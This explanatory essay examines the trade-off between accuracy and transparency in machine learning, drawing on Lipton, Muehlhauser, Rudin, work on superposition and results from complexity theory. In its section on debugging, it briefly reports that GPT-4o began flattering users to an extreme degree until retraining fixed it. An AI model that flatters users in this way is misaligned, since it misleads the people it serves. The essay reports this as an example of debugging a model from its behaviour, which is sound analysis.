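# Accuracy and transparency in machine learning: why they conflict, and whether a reliable system needs to be understood

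## What transparency means, and the argument that a reliable system can do without it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. The result is a model, a procedure that turns an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, into an output, such as a label or a risk score. People judge models mainly by performance, which is how well they do their task on cases not used in training. Transparency is a separate property, the degree to which a person can examine a model and find out how it produces its outputs. (Companies also use the word in a different sense, for publishing their data and policies.) Models that perform very well are often hard to understand, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

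*Interpretability in ML*, an overview of the field on the forum LessWrong, gives a small example of the choice this creates. It compares two programs trained to name the digit in a handwritten image, each limited to three yes-or-no questions per image. One uses questions about five measurements that are easy to picture: the brightness of the image, the brightness of its outline, the number of corners, the width and the height. For instance, it labels a digit less than 7.5 pixels wide as a 1, and a later question uses the number of corners to separate 4s from 7s. This program got 33 percent of its training images right. The other uses questions about the brightness of single pixels, out of the 784 in the image. It got 50 percent right on both training images and new ones, but a reader cannot tell why those pixels matter and not their neighbours. Both scores are poor (guessing would give about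 10 percent), but anyone choosing between the programs still has to weigh 17 percentage points of accuracy against rules that make sense.

### How models learn, and the main kinds of model

Training usually starts from examples with the right answers attached. A model has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how far its answers are from the right ones. Gradient descent, the standard method for large models, repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers hold back some of the examples and score the finished model on them to get its test accuracy. These examples normally come from the same source as the training ones, so a high score is good evidence that the model will do well on similar data, but weaker evidence that it will do well once conditions have changed.

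Linear models are the simplest family. They multiply each input by a weight and add up the results: y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Logistic regression, common in medicine and credit scoring, converts such a sum into a probability. An additive model gives each input its own curve, y = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ), so risk can rise with age up to a point and then level off. A person can plot each curve to inspect it. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in an answer, and both digit programs are decision trees. Random forests and boosted trees combine the outputs of many trees, which usually makes them more accurate and much harder to read.

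A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Open Philanthropy's 2015 notes, *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*, give the example of a greyscale image 64 pixels wide and 64 high, which the network treats as a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights to produce a new list, then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. This second step allows the relation between the image and the final list, which might hold one probability for each digit, to become extremely complicated. Without it, all the layers together would be equivalent to one linear model. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current language models have billions or trillions of parameters,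 and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

A model of that sort is a black box, meaning that people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation between them. An interpretable model is designed so that a person can follow its computation. The 2015 notes list transparency among the goals that had received far less work than accuracy. Part of the reason they give is that transparency is a property of the whole model, so it is awkward to train for, while accuracy can be scored one prediction at a time.

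### What it can mean to understand a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models "interpretable" without defining the word. He distinguished several possible meanings, three of which concern how the model works.

*Simulatability* means that a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but human patience varies only so much, so a model's size matters more than its type. Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently readable, since a deep decision tree or a linear model with a vast number of inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noted that trees are an ambiguous case, because the path from the top to one answer may be short even when the whole tree is enormous.

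*Decomposability* means that each part of the model (each input, parameter and step) has an explanation a person can grasp. For example, a question in a decision tree might read "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warned against trusting such explanations too much, because the weight on an input depends on which other inputs the model includes. Vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

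*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a single best solution, even on unseen data. Lipton pointed out that deep learning had no comparable guarantee, and that researchers did not understand why its training procedures worked well.

The digit programs show that a model can have one of these properties without the other. Anyone can run the pixel tree by hand with three lookups in a table of brightnesses, so it is simulatable. But its parts mean nothing to the person doing the lookups, so it is not decomposable. The readable tree needed ten levels of questions to reach about 50 percent, and a tree with ten levels can have 1,024 end points. At that size it is decomposable but not simulatable, because every question still makes sense but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind.

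*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, ranks the three properties as levels and treats any simulatable model as decomposable and algorithmically transparent too. The pixel tree is a counterexample, unless simulating a model requires knowing what its inputs mean. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the three properties to sort its candidate models, and it limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

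Lipton distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of a black box after training. The account might be a sentence of text, a heat map of the pixels that most affect the output, or a set of similar past cases. Producing it doesn't reduce performance, because the model is unchanged, but the account may not match what the model computes. Lipton described a game-playing system in which researchers used human players' explanations to train a second model to put the first one's strategy into words. This training rewards the second model for sounding like a player, whether or not it describes the system correctly. Heat maps can also be unreliable, since changing a single pixel can produce a very different map. Lipton added that people can only explain themselves post hoc. A doctor, for example, can give reasons for a diagnosis but cannot report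 what the neurons did.

Linear models are therefore not always more transparent than neural networks, despite the common belief that they are. Their training procedure is better understood, but to approach a network's accuracy they often need inputs that engineers have heavily reworked, and their weights then attach to quantities that no longer mean much to anyone. Lipton and colleagues had found this with medical records, where linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only by giving up decomposability.

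### The trade-off as MIRI described it in 2013

The idea that accuracy and transparency conflict dates back to at least 2001, when the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy conflicts with simplicity. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 essay by Luke Muehlhauser, is an early statement of the idea that focuses on AI safety. He wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and aimed to summarise a common view rather than defend his own. On that view, testing a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and a transparent system allows further checks, but many of the most useful methods are among the least transparent.

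Muehlhauser drew on Nusser's 2009 work on safety-related applications, which contrasted neural networks and support vector machines (another accurate, opaque method) with rule systems, decision trees and linear models. Nusser described the second group as usually limited in predictive performance, but distrusted black boxes in dangerous settings because high accuracy on the available data does not guarantee accuracy on every possible combination of inputs. Logic-based programs looked better in this respect because engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such a program meets its specification, as they have for flight control systems and pacemakers. Muehlhauser concluded that people who want safe AI could invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones more transparent.

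He then listed three questions that the common view leaves open. One is scale. A logical system with 200 rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a web of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but that may not hold for 100,000 rules against 100,000 nodes. Users can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability it assigns to a given statement. Another question is whether classing a system as logical or Bayesian helps predict its transparency at all, since engineers can write the same probabilistic model in either form. Lipton's later point about size makes both doubts look justified.

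The remaining question is how much of a system's transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the interface through which people inspect it. *Interpretability in ML* trains a linear model on the same handwritten digits and prints some of the weights as a column of decimals, which are meaningless to a reader. Arranged in the shape of the image and coloured by sign, the same model's weights for 0 form a ring with a blank centre. If a better display can make the weights this much easier to read, then some of what people call a model's opacity is a lack of tools, and transparency may require giving up less accuracy than a comparison of model families suggests.

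### The argument for doing without transparency

In his essay, Muehlhauser assumes that a system in a dangerous setting ought to be transparent. One can instead accept the trade-off between accuracy and transparency but question whether such a system needs to be transparent. The argument for this view has no recognised founding text, though several people have defended parts of it. Its steps are as follows.

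1. Higher performance tends to cost transparency.
2. People need transparency mainly for debugging, above all when a model is one part of a larger system.
3. A robust and self-contained system needs little debugging.
4. So such a system can do without transparency, and if AI systems become like this, transparency will matter less.

Debugging here means noticing, locating and explaining a fault, and repairing it without causing new ones. A system is robust if it keeps working as intended in all the conditions it will meet, including unusual and hostile ones. It is self-contained if its task is fixed, its inputs are known, people can judge its outputs without looking inside it, and it neither depends much on other components nor affects them much.

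The argument compares what is lost by making a system transparent with what is gained. Let *c* be the loss, *n* the number of faults the system will have over its life, and *s* the average benefit, per fault, of being able to look inside. Transparency is worthwhile when *n* × *s* is greater than *c*. Premise 1 makes *c* greater than zero, premise 2 leaves out every benefit except *n* × *s*, and premise 3 makes *n* small. The argument has a gap, because a small *n* is not enough if *s* is enormous, as it would be for a rare fault that kills people and that nobody would notice from the outputs alone.

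The closest early argument to this one came from Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reported a discussion in which LeCun held that the main advantage of interpretability is increased robustness, and that progress in transfer learning (carrying what a model has learned over to new situations) should bring robustness anyway, with no loss of effectiveness. This is close to premises 2 and 3, except that it concerns robustness instead of debugging. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, answered that developers need transparency to explain to the rest of the world what their systems are doing. Liang's reply challenges the word "mainly" in premise 2, and better engineering does not remove that objection.

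Premise 1 has wide support as a rule of thumb. Caruana, in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, wrote that deep networks, boosted trees and random forests are usually more accurate, while logistic regression, small trees and decision lists are usually more intelligible. One suggested reason for the conflict in neural networks is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Some sceptics go further and argue that faithful explanations must grow with the system until they are useless to people. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replied that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study undaunted, because the networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. That is a reason to keep trying to understand them, but it does not show that the conflict between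 accuracy and transparency is small.

Simply Statistics' *When do we need interpretability?* (2017) addresses premise 2 most plainly. It argues that for some applications a lack of interpretability is fine until something goes wrong, when whoever has to fix the machine needs to know what to adjust. *Importance of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's interpretability textbook, goes further, claiming that people can debug a model only when they can interpret it. Molnar's example is a classifier that mistakes some huskies for wolves because the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow.

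The claim is too strong. *Trust in AI* (2022) defines a bug as unwanted input-output behaviour, which testers can find from outside and developers can often fix by changing the training data or the loss function. Potts gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People detected the problem from the model's behaviour, and the company fixed it through further training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, it did so without examining the network's internals. This objection strengthens the conclusion, because if developers can debug a black box, transparency matters even less than premise 2 allows.

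Premise 3 is close to true by definition, but it is hard to find systems that fit it. Molnar's example of software that reads addresses on envelopes comes close. Its task is narrow, engineers have years of experience with it, and nobody uses it to learn about handwriting. But Muehlhauser's essay quotes a warning from John Fox, who worked on the safety of AI in medicine, that designers can hope to know all the relevant conditions only in a closed system, and every real system is open to some degree. Language models fit the premise far less well than the envelope reader does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. The forecast in premise 4 therefore needs its own support, because the rest of the argument could be sound for address readers and still not apply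 to language models.

Lipton nearly accepted this conclusion for the easy cases. If trusting a model means only being confident that it will perform well, he wrote, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability "would serve no purpose". He also warned against giving up predictive power just to ease an institution's suspicion of new methods. But he thought people demand interpretability when the test score leaves out something they care about. For example, an employer who uses a model to choose among applicants wants productive staff but also wants the choices to be ethical and legal, and no one has a good way to write ethics and legality into a loss function.

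## Why higher accuracy tends to make a model harder to understand

A developer who insists on a transparent model has fewer models to choose from. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, used this fact to study the cost of interpretability without having to define it. They assume only that someone can sort the candidate models into those that are interpretable, for the task and audience at hand, and those that are not. Call the full set of candidates H and the interpretable ones I. Since every model in I is also in H,

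lowest error rate in H ≤ lowest error rate in I.

Interpretable models are a subset of all models, however "interpretable" is defined. So even with unlimited data, the best interpretable model a developer could find can be no more accurate than the best model overall. This doesn't determine the size of the gap, which can be zero.

The common families of models roughly nest inside one another. A linear model is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines, and an additive model is a special case of a model that lets its inputs interact. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, call one model more expressive than another if it can approximate every function that the other can. Neural networks are among the most expressive models because large ones can approximate almost any function.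 For scientific work, Gambhir and colleagues often prefer the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough, so how much accuracy and transparency conflict depends on how much expressiveness a problem needs.

### Two symptoms that interact

Suppose that each of the four possible combinations of two symptoms, including neither, occurs in a quarter of patients. A patient is ill when exactly one symptom is present. Clerical errors have flipped 10 percent of the recorded diagnoses, so no model can match the records more than 90 percent of the time.

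| Symptom A | Symptom B | Correct answer | Rule: "ill if either is present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | healthy | healthy |
| yes | no | ill | ill |
| no | yes | ill | ill |
| yes | yes | healthy | ill |

An additive rule gives each symptom its own score, adds the scores to a constant, and predicts illness if the total is positive. No such rule can get all four rows right. The totals for the two "ill" rows would both have to be positive, and the totals for the two "healthy" rows would both have to be zero or less. But the two "ill" totals add up to the same number as the two "healthy" totals, because each pair of rows contains every score once and the constant twice. The best additive rule gets three of the four rows right. It matches 90 percent of records in those three rows and 10 percent in the fourth, for an average of 70 percent. The four-row table of correct answers matches 90 percent.

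In this case the more accurate model is still readable. More inputs make it harder to read, because a table covering *k* interacting yes-or-no inputs needs 2ᵏ rows, or 1,024 for ten inputs and over a million for twenty. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that additive models need extra terms for interactions, and that the number of possible terms grows exponentially. One extra term would fix the two-symptom rule, but ten inputs allow 1,013 interaction terms, including 45 pairs and 120 triples.

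A long table can still have a short description. The rule "ill if an odd number of the ten symptoms is present" fills in all 1,024 rows and fits in one sentence. Dziugaite and colleagues allow for this by classifying the written forms of models as interpretable or not, instead of the functions they compute, so the same function can be interpretable in one form and not in another. But most possible tables have no short description, because there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to fill in the answers, far more than there are short sentences.

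### Why a restricted model can still win

Because developers have limited data, Dziugaite and colleagues split a trained model's error into two parts. *Approximation error* is the lowest error that any model in the allowed set could reach. *Estimation error* is the additional error that comes from training on a finite sample. Restricting the set can never reduce approximation error, but it often reduces estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

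For example, consider an illness that depends on just one of ten independent symptoms, each present in half of patients. Again 10 percent of diagnoses are wrong, and the developer has 1,000 records. A full table has 1,024 rows, and about 38 percent of them will contain no patient. Most of the others will contain one or two, whose recorded diagnosis may be wrong. The table would score about 70 percent on new patients. If the developer allows only rules based on a single symptom, the right rule will match about 90 percent of the records and the others about half, so the developer will almost certainly pick the right one. That rule would score 90 percent on new patients. With 100,000 records, the table would have about 98 patients per row and score 90 percent too.

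Dziugaite and colleagues use this account to explain why some researchers report that interpretability reduces accuracy, while others report no loss or even a gain. Accuracy falls only when approximation error rises by more than estimation error falls. The loss should therefore be easier to see with large datasets, because more data reduces estimation error but not approximation error. Restricting the model may also help less than the classical account suggests. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) cites theoretical work suggesting that neural networks often avoid overfitting even when they have more parameters than training examples.

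### Features that people have no words for

Besides interactions, Crook and colleagues list a model's size and the kind of representation it uses as sources of opacity. A neural network, unlike a typical decision tree, can learn features that combine many inputs and match no human concept.

Such features matter most where single inputs mean little. Seet and colleagues contrast images and text with tabular data, in which each column is a distinct variable. On tabular data, boosted trees generally outperform neural networks, and additive models remain competitive, especially on small datasets. In an image, however, a single pixel means almost nothing. People recognise objects and understand sentences easily, but they struggle to describe how in terms of pixels or pieces of words. Crook and colleagues argue that this limits what engineers can achieve by hand. They point to image recognition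 and language processing, where decades of hand-designed features gave poor results and networks that learned their own features did much better.

Crook and colleagues were responding to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues that interpretable models can use any pattern a black box can, since the Rashomon set (all the models whose error is close to the lowest achievable) typically includes a simple one. Rudin also suspects that many of the "hidden patterns" that black boxes find are accidental correlations. Nobody has produced a simple and accurate model for images or language, though one would have been very valuable. This is evidence against Rudin's view in those areas, but it doesn't rule out that such a model exists and is too hard to find.

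### Superposition

Many neurons in a neural network respond to several unrelated features of the input, where a feature is a property such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The main proposed explanation is *superposition*, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed how it works in small networks. The network represents each feature as a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons. Because these directions can overlap, a network can store more features than it has neurons.

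Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Suppose that two neurons have to store amounts of red, green and blue. With one colour per neuron, there is no room for the third. But three arrows fit on a flat page at 120 degrees to one another:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The network stores a colour by adding the three arrows in proportion to the amounts of red, green and blue in it. The first neuron's value now rises with red and falls with green or blue, so it is not enough on its own to work out how much of any ingredient is present. Some colours also become impossible to tell apart. A dark red (one third red and nothing else) and a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue) both end up at the point (1/3, 0). If no colour contains more than two of the three ingredients,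 the values of the two neurons identify every colour.

Superposition works when features are *sparse*, meaning that most are absent from any given input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the benefit for the smallest case, two independent yes-or-no features and one neuron. Suppose each feature is present in a fraction *p* of inputs. If the neuron stores only one feature, the network makes *p* errors per input on average. If the neuron instead holds +1 for one feature and −1 for the other, a later layer can recover both unless they are both present and cancel out. Both features are then wrong, which gives an average of 2*p*² errors per input. With *p* at 5 percent, sharing the neuron cuts the errors from 0.05 to 0.005 per input, and sharing is better for any *p* below one half.

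Accuracy and transparency conflict directly when a network has more useful features than neurons, because mixing the features lowers the network's loss but makes single neurons unreadable. Mixing also defeats some simple inspection tools. In the one-neuron example, the best linear readout recovers only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are, so an investigator who relies on linear readouts could wrongly conclude that the network does not store them. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width if only a few are active at once.

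The evidence for superposition is clearest in toy models. *Toy Models of Superposition* warned that it was very unclear how far the results would generalise to real networks. Ivanitskiy and colleagues think there is now ample evidence from trained networks. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, noting that nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained model comes from superposition rather than other causes. For example, mixing can occur without crowding when two features have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, but an investigator can separate the features completely by rotating the axes.

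### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Size adds to all of these difficulties, and not only because people run out of patience. Some explanations are hard even for computers to find, according to results in complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses a model to reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or for a few facts about the paper that guaranteed rejection whatever else it contained. The table gives their results for models with yes-or-no inputs. "Easy" means that a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. "Hard" means that no method can do this unless P = NP, which most researchers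 doubt.

| Question about an output | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would alter the output? | easy | easy | hard |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee the output? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output? | hard | easy | harder still |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | easy | hard | hard |

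For a linear model, a computer can find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output by ranking the inputs by how much they contributed and taking them from the top until the output is guaranteed. For a tree, the questions along the path to the answer also guarantee the output, but some may be unnecessary, and finding the smallest set is NP-complete. Counting is hard for linear models because it resembles counting the ways to pack a knapsack. A computer can approximate the count efficiently for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues also showed that, given a further unproven assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

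These results support the common belief that neural networks are less interpretable than trees or linear models, but do not rank trees against linear models. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) found the same pattern for the different question of how much of an input could change without altering the output.

Simple models also become hard to explain once developers combine them. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied ensembles, which decide by a vote among several models. With only two linear models, finding the smallest change that alters the vote is computationally hard. Making the models smaller does not help if there can be many of them. Decision trees are easier to analyze, since most of the questions in the paper take polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed. But that time grows roughly as *m* to the power *k* for *k* trees with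 *m* end points each. Three trees with 100 end points each give a million combinations, and ten give 10²⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones, although a person reading the trees one at a time might well prefer the shallow ones.

Shapley values, a popular kind of explanation, divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs. Bassan and colleagues proved that they are hard to compute for ensembles of trees, but Seet and colleagues note that a standard algorithm, TreeSHAP, computes them exactly for random forests and boosted trees. Both can be true if they concern different outputs. When an ensemble adds up the scores of its trees, each input's credit for the total is the sum of its credits in the individual trees. Bassan and colleagues' proof concerns the final yes-or-no vote, where this shortcut fails.

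Additive models have a similar split. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found that if each input can take only a few fixed values, a computer can easily find both the smallest change and the smallest guarantee by trying every value to locate each curve's highest and lowest points. With continuous inputs, both are still easy to find if the curves are smooth splines (joined pieces of simple polynomials), but hard if each curve is itself a neural network or a set of boosted trees. Exact questions about a model's decisions can therefore be hard to answer even when the model has just one curve per input.

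Even a single decision tree can be hard to explain if the explanation has to cover only realistic inputs. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a tree that tells images of 0 from images of 1. A set of pixels normally counts as guaranteeing "0" only if the tree gives that answer for every setting of the other pixels, including settings that form a different digit or part of a cat. Excluding these irrelevant images requires a second model that recognises a realistic 0 or 1, and this model may have to be a neural network. Finding an explanation for the tree is then about as hard as finding one for the network.

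All of these results concern a computer's worst case, so a neural network might still be easy to explain in the cases that actually occur. Barceló and colleagues also do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability. A computer might quickly find a guarantee that lists 300 inputs, which would be of little use to a person. The results rule out a fast method that gives exact answers for every network, but they do not rule out approximate explanations or fast methods for networks with a convenient structure.

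### What comes from the task and what comes from training

Some opacity is inherent in the task. If ten inputs interact in a way that has no short description, any model that captures the pattern exactly must contain about as much detail as a full table of inputs and outputs. Unnamed features are inherent in a weaker sense, because people can extend their vocabulary to name them. The task may also explain some of the sharing of neurons between features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) separates incidental overlap between features from overlap that reflects real structure in the data. In its example, a network represents rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails in three dimensions. The network could represent the first three as arrows in a plane and the other two as opposite arrows along a line, which would reflect that the five features belong to two different games.

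Some opacity comes instead from how a model is trained. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and others on networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes placed several features on the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity then kept them there. This mixing does not improve accuracy, so in principle developers could remove it without making the model less accurate.

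Superposition proper depends on both the task, which determines how many features are useful, and the developer, who decides how many neurons there are. Developers can also train a network to keep its features separate, but Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, estimate that their version costs 8 to 14 times as much to train to a similar level of capability. Seet and colleagues trace part of the problem to hardware. Clusters of graphics processors can exchange large amounts of data quickly, which makes densely connected networks practical to train, and they argue that slower connections would encourage designers to build models with more separate parts. They argue largely by analogy. In the closest experiment they cite, penalising long connections during training produced more modular, readable networks with only a slight loss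 of performance, but the tasks were small.

A readable model can also be harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which finding a simple logical formula that fits the data is computationally intractable, while finding a larger and less readable one is not. A task can therefore have a simple solution that no practical training method will find.

The two-symptom illness shows that a model's form alone can make it hard to understand. A small neural network trained on enough records would also score 90 percent, but its weights would mean little to a reader, even though it would compute the same function as the four-row table. Anyone could recover the table by trying all four inputs. With ten symptoms, this would take 1,024 trials. With 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ inputs even if each pixel were only black or white, which is too many to try, so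 anyone looking for a simpler description of the network would have to look inside it.

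## When simple models are as accurate as complex ones

Leo Breiman wrote the best-known statement of premise 1 in 2001: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He had helped develop CART, a standard method for growing decision trees, and graded trees A+ for interpretability but only B for prediction. He had also invented random forests, and accepted that no doctor could interpret fifty trees at once.

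Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recounts an objection to Breiman from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac. Hoadley had found that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs did equally well on the test sample. His scorecard, which added up points, slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built from the same data. Breiman replied that the Fair Isaac method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it was the normal case.

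In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim mainly concerns tables whose columns mean something to people, such as age or number of previous arrests. Rudin wrote that deep networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better on such data than logistic regression or a short list of rules, provided the inputs are well prepared.

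Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, based on more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS produced three rules for the same task. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and the three rules made correct and mistaken predictions at similar rates. The rules might do better in practice because they need fewer inputs, so there are fewer chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries at random, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

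This is weaker evidence against premise 1 than it seems. COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, and it is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, not because it is complicated. Rudin notes that it would count as interpretable if it were published. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted arrests about equally well.

CORELS also trades some accuracy for simplicity. It searches for the list of rules that minimises

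share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If the developer sets λ to 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin claims that on this kind of data, a short list of rules loses very little accuracy.

### Why noise helps simple models

Rudin's 2025 explanation of why simple models can be as accurate as complex ones starts with noise. A problem is noisy if cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes, for example when two people with the same age and criminal record behave differently after release.

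Noise shrinks the advantage of the better model. Suppose that a complex model captures the true pattern exactly, while a simple one gets a fraction *d* of cases wrong. Now let chance reverse a fraction *p* of the outcomes. The complex model will be wrong in a fraction *p* of cases, and the simple one in

(1 − *d*)*p* + *d*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *d*(1 − 2*p*).

When chance reverses a fraction *p* of outcomes, the gap between the error rates of a simple model and a complex one shrinks from *d* to *d*(1 − 2*p*). If the simple model would otherwise miss 5 percent of cases and the complex model none, reversing 30 percent of outcomes reduces the gap from 5 percentage points to 2. The gap is also harder to detect because sampling error increases. With 1,000 test cases, sampling error is about 0.3 points for a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time, but about 1.4 points for one that is wrong 30 percent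 of the time.

Rudin then argues that because noise makes scores vary more between samples, a complex model that does well in training tends to do worse on new data. Developers therefore restrict their search to a simpler class of models. The Rashomon set, meaning the models that perform about equally well, makes up a larger share of this class. A large Rashomon set probably contains some models that are simpler still. Rudin illustrates this last step with polynomials. Some functions close to a given polynomial are smoother than the polynomial itself, and if "close" allows enough distance, some are polynomials of a lower degree.

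The argument holds only if the problem is noisy enough to produce many models of nearly equal accuracy and the simpler class can approximate the more complex one well. The two-symptom illness from the previous section shows that noise alone is not enough. With 10 percent of diagnoses wrong, the best additive rule was 20 points less accurate than the full table. With 40 percent wrong, it would still be 5 points less accurate, because no additive rule can approximate the true pattern.

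How well simple models approximate complex ones also depends on which models count as simple. Rudin suspects that Breiman was thinking only of linear models and CART trees. An additive model still fits on a page, but unlike a linear model, it can represent a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off. CART builds its trees by rules of thumb, while newer algorithms can search for the best small tree, which was impractical in 1984. Some of the loss of accuracy that Breiman saw in simple models may have come from the methods of his time.

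Rudin makes an exception for vision and language, classing both as problems without noise. If a photograph contains a chair, it always contains a chair, so *p* is zero and the gap between models does not shrink. This explanation fits language less well. Many different words can follow the opening of a sentence, so predicting the next word is very noisy, yet no simple model does it nearly as well as a large network. The more likely reason for the gap is that simple models cannot approximate what the network has learned.

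Crook and colleagues objected in 2023 that Rudin gave no rigorous reason to expect Rashomon sets to be large or to contain simple models. The argument from noise is a reasonable answer to the objection about size, at least for noisy problems. Whether the sets contain simple models depends on how well the simpler class of models approximates the complex one. This varies between datasets, so researchers have to measure it.

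### Comparisons across many datasets

In 2011, Johansson and colleagues compared opaque and transparent methods on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks. The opaque methods were generally more accurate, but the loss in accuracy from choosing a transparent one was limited, according to the summary in Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*. In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with five black-box models on 20 datasets and found the additive models competitive.

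*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is much larger. It compares nine transparent methods for predicting quantities on 137 real datasets, and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on another 79. It includes no black-box models, so it cannot directly measure how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a transparent one, but it shows how much the choice of transparent model matters.

The choice of transparent model matters a lot when predicting quantities. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are additive models fitted by boosting, ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was in the next group. Ordinary linear models were among the worst. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs were slightly ahead and a method called naive Bayes did badly, but the other five methods were hard to tell apart. A developer who insists on a linear model may therefore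 lose a lot of accuracy when predicting a quantity, even if a more flexible transparent model would have lost little.

The same comparison gives mixed support to Rudin's hopes for optimised trees. An algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree produced much smaller trees than the ordinary step-by-step method, but they were slightly less accurate. It also took about 100 times as long. The extra computing time would rarely matter for a model that people mean to use for years, since the limit for a final training run was five minutes on one processor core.

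Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but worse relative to other methods on larger ones, probably because its selection rule favoured short formulas too strongly. This fits Dziugaite and colleagues' explanation of why restrictions help most when data are scarce.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) directly compares black boxes with an additive model that has one curve for each input and one surface for each pair of inputs. Without tuning, the additive model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tabular datasets.

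Ranks do not show how large the losses were, but Dimitriadis and colleagues also published R² scores for 40 of the datasets, all of which involve predicting a quantity. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a model's predictions account for. A perfect model scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The additive model beat LightGBM, a popular version of boosted trees, on 23 of the 40 datasets. It trailed by less than 0.03 on nine of the other 17.

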